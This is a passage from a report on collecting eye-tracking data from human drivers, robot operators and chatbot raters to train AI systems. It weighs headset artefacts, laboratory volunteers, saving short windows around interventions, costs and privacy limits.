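GazeCapture also shows only where people looked when asked to look at a dot in an app. It helps to build a cheap eye tracker, but it contains no interventions or judgements, so a company would still have to record its own overseers at work.

Headsets and smart glasses with built-in trackers can record gaze without a separate device. GAZEMANI and DAA both used headsets, and the Kanpur drivers wore glasses that look much like ordinary spectacles. Abdrabou and colleagues expect eye tracking to become more common in such products. If overseers already wear them for work, the hardware for recording gaze will cost almost nothing extra.

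The device can change where people look, though. Ishida and colleagues had people do the same task with their bare hands, with several robot grippers and with headsets. Some devices drew people's gaze away from the object and towards the gripper they were trying to control. Models trained on that gaze sometimes did worse than models trained without gaze data. Not every headset has this problem, since headset gaze clearly helped Zhou and colleagues' robots. But a company should test its own device before collecting thousands of hours with it.

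*TAVIS* (2026) uses a headset to record the direction of the operator's head instead of tracking their eyes. A fixed marker in the middle of the display keeps their eyes still, so they have to turn their head to look at something. The researchers collected 2,200 robot demonstrations this way. The method would be dangerous for drivers because it prevents the quick glances they depend on.

Paid volunteers can replace workers in some studies. BDD-A's researchers argued that people in a laboratory are more focused than drivers because they don't have to control a car. When volunteers watched the DR(eye)VE videos, their combined attention covered more driving-relevant objects than the original drivers' gaze, but this comparison favours the laboratory because it set several viewers against one driver. *CoCAtt* (2021) calls video viewing cost-effective but less credible, because the viewers are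 not driving, and instead uses a simulator in which people steer.

Neither method works well for the braking example. Volunteers who watch a dashboard video can't respond to a glance the camera didn't capture. In a simulator, a designer can make a pedestrian look up at the car and measure who brakes, but the designer has to think of the cue first, so simulators are better for testing suspected cues than for discovering new ones.

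### Saving only the seconds around an intervention

A fleet can also record real drivers but keep very little. Suppose each car holds recent data in temporary memory and saves 20 seconds around an event, twice an hour. The share it keeps is

(2 × 20) / 3,600 ≈ 1.1%

The illustrative fleet's 540 terabytes of scene video would shrink to about 6 terabytes. Anyone who broke into the system would find only four minutes of each six-hour shift, and most private conversations would be gone.

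The drivers would still have to wear and calibrate the glasses all day, so the company would save nothing on either. It would also keep nearly 17 hours of each driver's gaze a year, and software can identify a person from a few seconds of gaze data. The windows mainly keep private what drivers do and say between interventions.

The engineers would lose the moments when nobody intervened, which they need for comparison. Drivers might look at a pedestrian before 60% of their interventions, but also during 60% of ordinary 20-second stretches, in which case the looks would not help explain why they braked. Without the ordinary stretches, the engineers could mistake pedestrians for an important cause.

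One remedy is to save an extra 20 seconds from a random moment each hour. The fleet would then keep 1.7% of its footage, or about 9 terabytes. Many random moments would show an empty road, so it would be better to save some moments when a pedestrian stood at the kerb and the driver let the car continue. The car's software can detect that situation even though it can't detect the glance. A company could then compare how drivers looked at pedestrians when they braked with how they looked when they let the car continue.

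### Which limit comes first?

For a laboratory, the first limit is people's time. Volunteers can leave without losing their livelihood, and the researchers may already own a tracker. But each participant needs instructions and calibration, and someone has to check and label the recordings. In GazeAct, each of the 20 operators performed 600 demonstrations, which took five hours of movement, excluding setup and breaks. Cheap cameras and automatic labelling would help laboratories the most, although accidents would still be rare.

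A vehicle fleet could probably afford the recordings. In the illustrative budget, they cost €9 an hour if the company studies only interventions and deletes the eye images, compared with €30 for an hour of staff time. Where drivers have a say, through the works council in Munich or a contract like the one at UPS, the first limit is likely to be getting permission. Event windows and a ban on disciplinary use might help secure it. Where the company only has to notify its drivers, the main problem is accuracy, because a typical pair of eye-tracking glasses can't reliably show whether a driver is looking at a pedestrian or a van 30 metres away.

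A rating platform, by contrast, could ask thousands of people to switch on a webcam at almost no cost, and many would agree because they need the work. However, a webcam can show which answer a rater looked at but not which line. Even with a better tracker, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found only small differences between good and bad answers. Sending 5,000 raters a consumer tracker at $100 to $1,000 each would cost $500,000 to $5 million, and no one has yet shown that the data improves a chatbot enough to justify that. If someone did show this, privacy would be the next limit, because the equipment would record people in their own homes.
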